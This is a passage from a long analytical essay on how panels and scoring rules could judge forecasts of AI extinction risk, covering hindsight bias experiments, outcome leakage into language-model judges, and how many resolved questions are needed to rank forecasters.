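Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no estimate of extinction risk from AI is well enough grounded to guide policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, so it must be able to justify the probability it relies on. They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic.

Induction estimates probabilities from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and although choosing the comparison group takes judgment, the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could be compared with other withdrawals from international agreements. For AI extinction, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan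 and Kapoor answer that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction derives a probability from a reliable model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause one. The main unknowns about AI are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but their assumptions are much less well supported, and their estimates don't address loss of control.

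A forecaster with neither past cases nor a model can offer only a subjective estimate, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and that a good record cannot rule out a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million questions to tell the two apart with the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

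Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. The forecasters differ only on risks below 1%, so a test made up only of such risks would need about 1,000 questions. Researchers could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration, but they would have to assume that someone who exaggerates the risk of bank failures or epidemics also exaggerates the risk from AI.

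### Replies to the argument

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Hickman, who used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, also argues that numbers show how opinion responds to news. Two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the combined forecast on the website Metaculus jumped to 70%, while some commentators still predicted no invasion.

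A panel can also find mistakes in numerical forecasts without knowing the right answer, as one of Hickman's examples shows. A skeptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures conflict, because the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's total. A panel could rule that the forecasts were inconsistent even if its members disagreed about AI.

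One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can justify a high probability, nobody can justify being confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That principle settles who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't make a low probability better supported than a high one.

Some decisions may not need an exact probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology that we can't be confident of surviving. This condition is easier to meet than a 1% chance of extinction, so people who disagree about the probability of extinction might still agree that the condition is met.

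These replies show that probabilities can be useful without being precise, but they do not supply the grounding that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. Their argument gives good reason to expect the range of probabilities a panel considers justified for human extinction from AI to be wide, perhaps spanning more than a factor of ten. It gives less reason to think that a panel could never call a forecast unreasonable.

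Another reader noted that a panel would first have to agree on whether to judge the risk with or without government intervention. Otherwise, judges who agree about the technology could give very different probabilities if some assume that governments will step in and others assume they won't. We can state the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such clean baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

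### Who sits on the panel

Suppose two people had forecast the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, one at 0.5% and the other at 2%. A panel that judged 0.38% to be justified, like the median superforecaster, would score the 0.5% forecast as better, while a panel that chose 3%, like the median expert, would score the 2% forecast as better. The organizers could therefore reverse the result by choosing a different panel, even with no new evidence about AI.

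Mixing the groups does not remove the problem. Suppose that on a panel of nine, every superforecaster says 0.38% and every expert says 3%. The median ruling is 0.38% with five superforecasters and 3% with five experts, so replacing one superforecaster with an expert multiplies it by almost eight. The same replacement would move the mean only from about 1.5% to 1.8%, but one extreme judge can distort a mean. The real groups' opinions overlapped, so one replacement would usually matter less than in this example.

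A larger panel would not help either if the organizers kept drawing from the same pool. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. But excluding everyone with such views would also mean selecting panelists by opinion.

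The wording of the question may also matter. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less. Organizers could check by using odds in the question for half of the judges and percentages for the other half.

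Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the published medians could become anchors for later panels, especially if judges earn rewards for predicting one another. Later panels might then agree more closely, but if members settled on 3% because they remembered the figure from 2022, their agreement would add no evidence.

Organizers could have each group rule separately and count only the comparisons on which the groups agree. Suppose the groups rule 0.38% and 3%. If two forecasters gave 0.5% and 30%, both rulings would favor the 0.5% forecast under either the quadratic or the logarithmic scoring rule. If they gave 0.5% and 2%, the rulings would favor different forecasts, and the organizers would have to leave the two forecasters unranked.

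## Whether the judges should know what happened

Organizers must decide whether the judges may know the outcome. In experiments since the 1970s, people who know that an event happened have tended to give higher estimates of how likely it was beforehand than people who don't know. Most psychologists treat this hindsight bias as a mistake. Some philosophers answer that what happened is evidence of what was likely, so a sensible judge should take it into account. Both could be right, because a judge with good reason to raise an estimate may still raise it too far.

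### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, reports the best-known experiments. Students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One account described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. The table shows the average answers of the English-speaking students.

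| Outcome | Probability if not told what happened | Probability if told this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also affected which facts students thought had mattered. Students who read of a British victory rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after some defeats at 5.8 out of 7 on average, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

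In a second experiment, Fischhoff reported an outcome but asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third, students tried to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the reported outcome gained 8.7 points. A panel would therefore probably fail to ignore what happened just by resolving to.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to forecast President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities, then asked which events they thought had happened. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters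 of the students (67% after two weeks and 84% after several months) mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had.

The students therefore remembered few surprises. They believed that a tenth of the events they had originally rated impossible had happened, yet they remembered giving very few of the events that happened a probability below 30%. Written forecasts protect a panel from this memory error, but the panel must still work out what probability the evidence supported.

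*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) came closer to a panel's task. In the experiment, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire an operator to watch the river all winter and prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The other students heard nearly identical testimony at a trial, after a flood in the bridge's first winter, and decided whether the city should have hired one. The judge told the trial group to use only what the city could have known when it decided.

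Before the flood, 24% of the students would have hired the operator. After it, 58% of a second group held the city responsible for not doing so. A third group heard the same trial but was told to think of other ways events could have turned out, and 56% of them held the city responsible.

Kamin and Rachlinski also report the average flood probability given by students on each side of the question. Combining those figures gives an overall average of about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. This modest rise crossed the 10% line, which may be why the share of students who thought the operator necessary more than doubled. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the students may also have reached a verdict first and then chosen a number to fit it. If organizers ask a panel only whether the justified probability was above a threshold, a small bias could also reverse the panel's answer.

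The evidence for hindsight bias is broad but not uniform. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found it in surgeons, nurses and voters. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study, and only one succeeded. That one had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect.

### Why the outcome may be evidence

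None of these experiments shows how likely the event was, given the evidence available beforehand. Fischhoff accepts that some of the rise could reflect genuine learning. He asks who could refute an estimate of zero, 7% or 98.6% for the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s, since the absence of a war rules out only 100%. But looking back in *Judgment and Decision Making*, he says that his experimental tasks did distinguish the bias from "the genuine learning that can come with knowing what happened".

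An outcome can teach people about the world without changing what the earlier evidence supported. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the next ball has a 50% chance of being blue. If it is blue, the estimated share of blue balls should rise, to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. But 50% was still the right forecast for the fifth draw, and a panel that ruled that 57% was justified would penalize the forecaster for not knowing the result.

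Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, gives two reasons why judges can also learn something about the earlier evidence from the outcome. One is that judges rarely have everything the forecaster had. A railroad employee has seen the track, and a jury has only heard about it. If a train derails, the jury has more reason to think the employee had seen signs of danger. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, describes special education cases that involve a similar inference. Courts ask whether a school's plan was reasonably calculated to help a child, but parents often bring test results showing that the child made no progress.

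Hedden's other reason applies even to judges who have all the evidence, because they may have misread it. Hedden imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two versions of a step in the calculation is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the person gets cancer, the first version was almost certainly right. The outcome gives the analyst a better idea of what the data supported, even though the data have not changed.

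Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, turns this idea into an argument with three premises. His example is a basketball star choosing between Cleveland and Miami. A fan has studied the evidence and thinks it favors Cleveland, but isn't sure. The premises, put a little more simply than in the paper, are:

1. Before the event, we should be more confident that it will happen if we assume that the evidence favors it than if we assume that the evidence does not.
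2. In general, if something is more likely when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, seeing it happen is evidence for the hypothesis.
3. There is no special reason for this rule to fail when the hypothesis is about what the evidence favored.

It follows that if the player chooses Miami, the fan has gained some evidence that Miami was the reasonable prediction all along.

Bronfman supports the first premise by comparing good reasoning to an expert. If a better lawyer has read the same documents and thinks a ruling is legal, we should be more confident that it is. We should give at least as much weight to what perfect legal reasoning would conclude. Bronfman allows some exceptions. For example, if a liferaft is less likely to reach shore when full, strong evidence that it is safe would lead more people to board it, making it less safe. Similarly, if a warning based on strong evidence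 persuades people to prevent a disaster, the fact that no disaster happened does not suggest that the evidence was weak.

One objection to the third premise is that good evidence is sometimes misleading, so a surprising result proves nothing. Bronfman answers with the example of a coin that is either fair or two-headed. Ten heads in a row could come from a fair coin, but they are still evidence that the coin is two-headed. He also considers the objection that it is unfair to criticize people using facts they could not have known. He thinks the unfairness lies in the critic's air of superiority, since the critic might have made the same prediction. The critic can avoid this by saying that the outcome has helped everyone see a better way to reason.

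The most serious objection is to Hedden's second reason. It seems that pure thought could discover what a body of evidence supports, so a perfectly rational judge would already know it and would have nothing to learn from the outcome. Hedden replies that even someone with perfect logic might not know how to weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. He also borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a flawless reasoner learns that she has taken a drug that causes unnoticed errors in 99% of people. She should doubt her conclusions even if she is among the 1% the drug doesn't affect.

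Hedden doesn't claim that these replies are decisive, but a panel doesn't need them to be, because real judges are not perfect reasoners. When the median expert puts the risk of extinction from AI at eight times the median superforecaster's figure, no panelist should be certain they have read the evidence correctly. The argument therefore shows that learning the outcome should usually move a ruling toward that outcome, but not by how much. Bronfman doesn't try to measure how strong the outcome is as evidence, and Hedden accepts that people may adjust too much.

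Some misremembering is reasonable for a similar reason. People who have forgotten their forecast, but trust their own judgment, should guess a higher number after learning that the event happened. This doesn't apply to someone who can look up the number. Even among people who have forgotten, sensible guesses would on average match the forecasts they actually gave for the events that happened, with some guesses too high and others too low. Most of Fischhoff and Beyth's students erred in the same direction, which suggests that they adjusted their guesses too much.

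### How far a ruling should move

Suppose a judge is evenly unsure whether the evidence supported 10% or 1%. Without knowing the outcome, the judge would rule 5.5%, the average of the two. The event is ten times as likely if 10% was right, so if it happens, the judge's confidence in 10% should rise from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 91%

If the event does not happen, the same calculation uses 0.90 and 0.99 in place of 0.10 and 0.01. Those numbers are close together, so the judge learns very little.

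| What the judge knows | Confidence that 10% was right | Confidence that 1% was right | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the outcome | 50% | 50% | 5.5% |
| The event happened | 91% | 9% | 9.2% |
| It did not happen | 48% | 52% | 5.3% |

There is a general formula for these rulings. Let a be the ruling the judge would give without knowing the outcome, and let v be the variance of the probabilities the judge considers possible. The event multiplies the weight on each probability by that probability, so the new ruling is the average squared probability divided by the average probability. The average squared probability is a² + v, which gives

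ruling if the event happened = a + v/a

ruling if it did not = a − v/(1 − a)

In the example, a is 0.055 and v is 0.045², or about 0.002. A judge who is certain what the evidence supported has a v of zero and should not revise their estimate. For rare events, a is small, so a judge with any doubt should revise their estimate much more when the event happens than when it doesn't.

The formula also gives the amount of doubt that would justify the shifts in the experiments. Fischhoff's students gave each of the four outcomes about 25% on average, and a reported outcome gained 10.8 points. That gain would be reasonable if a student's uncertainty about the right figure had a standard deviation of about 16 points. For the rise from 9% to 13% in the flood experiment, the standard deviation would need to be about six points. Both amounts of doubt seem plausible for a student who has just read a paragraph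 about the Gurkhas or listened to witnesses disagree about a river. These average shifts are therefore weak evidence that people were irrational.

Baron and Hershey's gambles are better evidence of a mistake, although participants rated decisions rather than estimating probabilities. Participants knew the odds, so the outcome gave them no new information about those odds, but it still changed their ratings.

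Suppose that when an event happens, a panel rules that a probability of 40% was justified beforehand, and when it doesn't, the panel rules 5%. A judge could reasonably reach both rulings only by starting at 7.7% and being very unsure of that figure. For example, the judge might have thought there was a 19% chance that the evidence supported 40% and an 81% chance that it supported zero. If the panel had no such doubts beforehand, it is biased. It adds 35 percentage points when the event happens, so it is partly judging the outcome while claiming to judge the evidence.

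A forecaster scored against this panel under the quadratic rule does best to report the average ruling they expect. Someone who believes 10% expects

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

and should report that. Someone who believes 1% should report about 5.4%, and someone who believes 50% should report 22.5%. The panel's bias therefore encourages forecasters to exaggerate small risks and understate large ones.

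The careful judge in the first example gives the forecaster who believes 10% even more reason to report a lower number. That forecaster expects an average ruling of 5.7%, mainly because the judge is unsure about the evidence. Hiding the outcome would lower that average further, to 5.5%. The forecaster can reduce the judge's doubt by explaining why the evidence supports 10%, but this won't help with a panel that reacts to the outcome itself.

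The biased panel does the most harm when the event happens. It then gives a 40% forecast a perfect score and a 10% forecast a penalty of 0.09. The careful judge, who rules 9.2%, gives the 40% forecast a penalty of 0.095 and the 10% forecast almost none. If the evidence supported 10%, the biased panel has rewarded an alarmist forecaster who got lucky.

### Hiding the outcome or ruling early

According to Kamin and Rachlinski, researchers have tried to prevent this bias by telling people about it, urging them to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers, all without success. Making people write down reasons why things might have turned out differently has helped somewhat. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect their own instructions failed because students only had to imagine other outcomes.

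Hiding the outcome would be more reliable. Hedden warns that it may be a step in the wrong direction, because judges lose evidence. For rare events, they lose little on average. In the example with 10% and 1%, knowing the outcome reduces the judge's expected squared error by only about 4%, because the event probably won't happen and its absence is weak evidence. If the event does happen, knowing the outcome helps much more, and raises the judge's estimate from 5.5% to 9.2%.

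Organizers can get most of this benefit without telling the judges what happened. They could ask each judge for a range of possible probabilities with a weight on each, then use the formula to adjust the ruling once the outcome is known. A judge who felt sure of 5.5% could not then jump to 40%. The adjustment would depend on the judge's weights, so an overconfident judge's ruling would move too little. It would also leave out Hedden's first reason, that a disaster suggests somebody had evidence the panel has not seen. Organizers could look for such evidence separately, but if they searched only after disasters, they would tend to find evidence that the risk was high.

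Hiding the outcome is often difficult. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to let jurors decide whether a defendant was careless before they hear about the accident, but the jurors would probably guess that there had been one. The question can also reveal the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. To avoid such clues, organizers should wait until either answer could be known, then send judges the cases in which nothing happened along with the others.

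A panel can avoid hindsight entirely by ruling before anyone knows the outcome, as Karger and colleagues' forecasters did when they predicted each other's medians. This may be the only way to keep the outcome from human judges of extinction risk, because they could meet afterwards only if humanity had survived. But private information, such as an unpublished test result, may not have come out by then. The panel could rule early and again later, and publish both figures. If the second was much higher, the judges would have to point to new evidence about what people knew at the time or show that their earlier doubts justified the change.

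No matter when the panel rules, somebody should collect the evidence at the time of the forecast. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts mattered once they had read an outcome, and a researcher who assembles a file after a disaster is likely to do the same. Even judges who didn't know the outcome would then be reading evidence chosen by someone who did.

### AI judges that cannot know the outcome

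A person can't unlearn a famous event, but developers can train an AI model only on text written before it. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it learned later is easier, but this worked only partly when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine language models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some settled before the models' training data ended and the rest afterwards, and told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on the questions whose answers they could have seen, and the instruction removed only 48% of the performance gap between the two sets.

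The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. The model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.14, and the one whose data ended earlier scored 0.20. On newer questions, which neither had seen, the two performed about equally well.

Reading a model's explanation doesn't reveal the problem. Among the models trained specifically to reason step by step, 99% of explanations contained no apparent information from after the cutoff. Yet these models had a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did. Like Fischhoff's students, they could answer as if the outcome were unknown while information about it still influenced their probability estimates.

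Organizers could instead use a model whose training ended before the event and let it search for older articles, but search engines are poor at keeping out later information. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo to collect about 100 pages for each of roughly 390 forecasting questions.

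| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Revealed the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since their publication date. For example, a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 included launches up to 2023. Other old articles had sidebars with recent headlines, and some pages showed the wrong date. On 93 questions from 2025, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time. When it read only pages that contained major later information or the answer itself, its score improved to 0.11.

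Filters can remove most leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter still revealed later facts. If leaks were independent, a judge who read 20 such results would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a second AI model flagged a possible leak in at least one search result for 14 of 76 questions. But leaks don't always affect the results much. *AIA Forecaster* rescored its system as if it had answered 50% to every question with several suspected leaks, and concluded that leakage had made no material difference.

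Subtler leaks are harder to filter out. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page was old, the selection would still reflect later events. They also found signs that models have information about events after their stated cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2023, though it could have guessed the date from earlier news.

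*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch on books, newspapers and other texts from before 1931. Although the researchers filtered the texts, the model's answers include some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old documents can carry later introductions and footnotes, and some have the wrong date. The researchers also used modern AI models to train it to hold a conversation, which they admit affected its behavior.

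Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over that second stage in *A Language Model from 1913*. To train their model to answer questions, they used responses built almost entirely from words in texts published before 1914. They also removed library stamps and other modern additions from the scanned books, but say that leaks are still difficult to eliminate completely.

Such models are still too weak to make good judges. On a set of hard school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 28% right, not much better than guessing among four answers, while a smaller modern model got 52%. Some models have more recent cutoffs, including the 12 in *DatedGPT* (2026), one for each year from 2013 to 2024. But *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of this kind as substantially smaller and weaker than the leading models that anyone can download.

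A model without information about the outcome can still judge the evidence poorly. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Levine and colleagues' model predicts that a second world war is unlikely, even though it has picked up some facts about one. That prediction might have been a fair reading of the evidence in 1930 or poor reasoning by a weak model, and we can't tell which from the fact that war came.

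For forecasts made today, organizers could save a copy of a strong current model, along with the evidence available now, and ask for its ruling in 2040, so they wouldn't need to reconstruct the past. The model's training data would contain nothing about the years in between. But its ruling would reflect the opinions about AI risk of the people who wrote and selected that data, so it would help to save models from several developers and compare their rulings.

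## How much a small number of outcomes can show

If the first ball drawn is red, Ben, who said 60%, is ahead of Anna, who said 10%. Two draws of any other color then put Anna ahead, and she has a 98% chance of being ahead after six draws. So few draws are enough because the two forecasts are 50 percentage points apart. Forecasts of rare disasters are usually much closer together, even when one is ten times the other, so it takes far more outcomes to tell which is better.

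### Ten percent against one percent

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance for each of many unrelated events. One forecaster says 10% every time and another says 1%. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Says 1% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen (9 in 10) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Event happens (1 in 10) | 0.9801 | 0.81 |
| Long-run average | 0.0981 | 0.09 |

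When the right probability is 10%, a forecaster who says 1% gets a better score than one who says 10% on the nine questions in ten where the event doesn't happen. But each non-event is only weak evidence for the 1% forecast. It has a 99% probability if 1% is right and a 90% probability if 10% is right, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. An event is ten times as likely if 10% is right, so one event outweighs 24 non-events.

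To see how many questions it takes for the better forecaster to pull ahead, write p for the justified probability and q for the rival's forecast. On each question the better forecaster gains (q − p)² on average, while luck moves the gap between them by a typical amount of 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)). Over n questions the gain grows in proportion to n and the luck only in proportion to √n. The better forecaster leads with about 95% probability once the total gain is 1.645 times the typical luck, which happens when

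n ≈ 10.8 p(1 − p) / (q − p)²

Telling a 10% forecaster from a 1% forecaster takes about 120 questions. Counting events directly gives much the same answer. The 10% forecaster leads if more than 5.5% of the events happen, which means at least seven out of 120. If 10% is the correct probability, the expected number is twelve, and the probability of seven or more is 96%. After only ten questions, the 10% forecaster leads 65% of the time.

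| Justified probability | Rival forecast | Questions needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 120 | 12 |
| 5% | 1% | 320 | 16 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 460 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,300 | 13 |

The third row uses the median probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave in 2022 for human extinction from AI by 2100. It shows how many questions with risks of that size would be needed if the experts were right. In every row, a dozen or more of the events have to happen, whereas the 25-year study of nuclear proliferation had five.

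These numbers depend on the scoring rule and the standard of proof. With the logarithmic rule, comparing forecasts of 10% and 1% takes only about 65 questions, because the rule penalizes the 1% forecast more heavily when an event happens. With the Brier score, about 12 questions are enough if organizers accept a 70% chance that the better forecaster leads. These calculations all assume that the questions are independent, which real questions seldom are.

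### Ranking election forecasters

A forecaster's record in US presidential elections can build up very slowly. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a skilled forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. It assumes that elections are independent of one another and that forecasters never get better or worse, which favors a quick answer. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, matching FiveThirtyEight's record of three correct calls in the previous four elections, would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit. One who is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years.

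They also compared probability forecasts, assuming that the favorite's true chance in every election is 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A forecaster who always says 89% then needs 28 years to get reliably ahead of one who always says 50%, and 2,588 years, or 647 elections, to get reliably ahead of one who always says 85%. The formula above gives almost the same answer for the second comparison, about 660 elections.

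Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, but even with these results, it can take decades to show that one forecast is better than another. Grimmer and colleagues simulated 4,000 years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, which made FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast perfect for those elections, and compared it with four other real forecasts. Judged by Brier scores for the states, the perfect forecast took between 56 and 88 years to clearly outperform each of the others. Judged by the average error in Electoral College votes, it took 2,612 years to clearly outperform one of them and more than 4,000 for another. Real elections change over time, so the actual waits would probably be longer.

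States add so little because forecasters tend to be right or wrong about many of them at once. If the polls miss a group of voters in Ohio, they probably miss the same group in Michigan. When N results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance formula in the paper implies that they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 states are worth 4.6 independent results, and even an unlimited number of states would be worth only five.

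Questions about a single subject have the same problem. Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of one type of mpox before 2025. The answers were correlated because they all depended largely on how far the disease spread. Metaculus notes that questions in tournaments on AI progress are also highly correlated. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had 38 settled short-term questions by mid-2025, some on the same subject, so it fell well short of 120 independent questions.

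Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, compared them with prices on the prediction market Polymarket for 16 Senate races in the November 2026 midterms. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market, assuming that Mary Peltola won the undecided race in Alaska. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters had given the Democrat a higher probability than the market had, and all four Democrats won. Those races account for about four-fifths of the gap in scores. If the Democrats had lost just Iowa and Ohio, the market would have had the better score. The superforecasters may well be better than the market, but even if they are not, a good night for the Democrats would have produced the same result.

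Forecasts of vote shares carry more information than forecasts of winners because they can be judged by the size of their errors. But four elections were not enough to show which of the two main schools of presidential forecasting was more accurate. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the national vote in 2008 and 2012, and forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's record came closer in 2016 and 2020. Their average errors over the four elections were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points.

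Grimmer and colleagues think that judging forecasters by their reasoning instead of their results works only for weeding out bad methods. One political scientist proposed an index that combined accuracy with simplicity, reproducibility and how early the forecast was made, and another called the index arbitrary. Such criteria can rule out psychics and animals said to predict results, but serious forecasters can go on dismissing each other's assumptions until there is more data. A panel that judges reasoning may therefore not settle close disputes, but this does not show that it would do worse than a handful of outcomes.

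### Panel error against luck

On a single question, a panel's ruling can easily be a better guide to the justified probability than the outcome is. If 10% was justified, the outcome (counted as 0% or 100%) misses by 10 points nine times in ten and by 90 points otherwise. Its typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error, is 30 points, so a ruling with a smaller typical error is the better guide by that measure. Because the measure gives great weight to large misses, a panel that was always 20 points off would count as the better guide, even though the outcome would be closer nine times in ten.

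Outcomes catch up as questions accumulate, because luck averages out and a bias that all the rulings share does not. Suppose organizers want to know whether a forecaster's many 10% forecasts were too high overall, so they need the average justified probability across n questions. Let b be the panel's shared bias and s the typical size of the errors that vary independently from one ruling to the next. The expected squared errors are

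using outcomes: 0.09/n

using rulings: b² + s²/n

With a bias of 3 points, b² is 0.0009, which equals 0.09/n at n = 100. Beyond 100 questions, the shared bias alone adds more error than the luck in the outcomes. With a bias of 1 point, the threshold is 900 questions. In practice, outcomes can become as accurate as the alternative much sooner, as they did after about five questions in Witkowski and colleagues' test of a crowd-based proxy.

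Correlation between questions changes this comparison in the panel's favor. If the outcomes have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, their average will typically miss the justified probability by at least 3 points, however many questions there are. Questions about AI that all depend on the same few years of progress could easily be this correlated. A panel with a 3-point bias and little other error would then be as accurate as the average of any number of outcomes.

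Organizers would also struggle to discover the bias, which starts to matter long before anyone can be confident that it exists. They could compare the panel's rulings with the outcomes of settled questions, but luck in those outcomes would hide a small error. At risks of around 10%, it would take about 400 independent questions for a 3-point bias to reach twice the standard error (the typical error in the average).

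A panel can be nearly right about what probability was justified and still pick the worse of two forecasters. Under the quadratic rule, the forecast closer to the panel's ruling wins. If one forecaster said 10%, which was justified, and the other said 1%, a ruling of 5% is only 5 points off, but the 1% forecaster wins because 5% is closer to 1% than to 10%. Adding questions doesn't help if the panel makes the same mistake each time. It would pick the 1% forecaster on all 120 questions, while scoring against the outcomes would probably put the 10% forecaster ahead.

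The panel's ruling favors the right forecaster if it falls above 5.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If rulings follow a bell curve around 10% with a typical error of 3 points, a single ruling picks the right forecaster 93% of the time, compared with 10% for a single outcome. The logarithmic rule lowers the dividing line to about 4%, so under that rule a ruling of 5% would also favor the right forecaster. Organizers should therefore choose the scoring rule before they see the ruling.

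### ForecastBench

Researchers can also learn more from the outcomes they have. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to do this in ForecastBench, its continuing contest between AI systems and human forecasters, by removing some of the luck from each score. Half of the contest's questions come from datasets, such as economic statistics and counts of protests, and the other half, called "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

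In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions that AI models also answered (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.122 for the best model, a gap very unlikely to be due to luck (p < 0.001).

Those scores rested partly on crowd forecasts. Until a market question settled, the researchers used the previous day's crowd forecast from the question's source website as a proxy for the outcome, and scored each forecast by its squared distance from that proxy. They replaced the score once the answer was known. All the top-scoring models had seen an earlier version of the crowd forecast. Proxy scores also leave out the unavoidable error from chance, p(1 − p), so they tend to be lower than final scores. This could make comparisons misleading when forecasters answer different questions, but not when they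 all answer the same ones.

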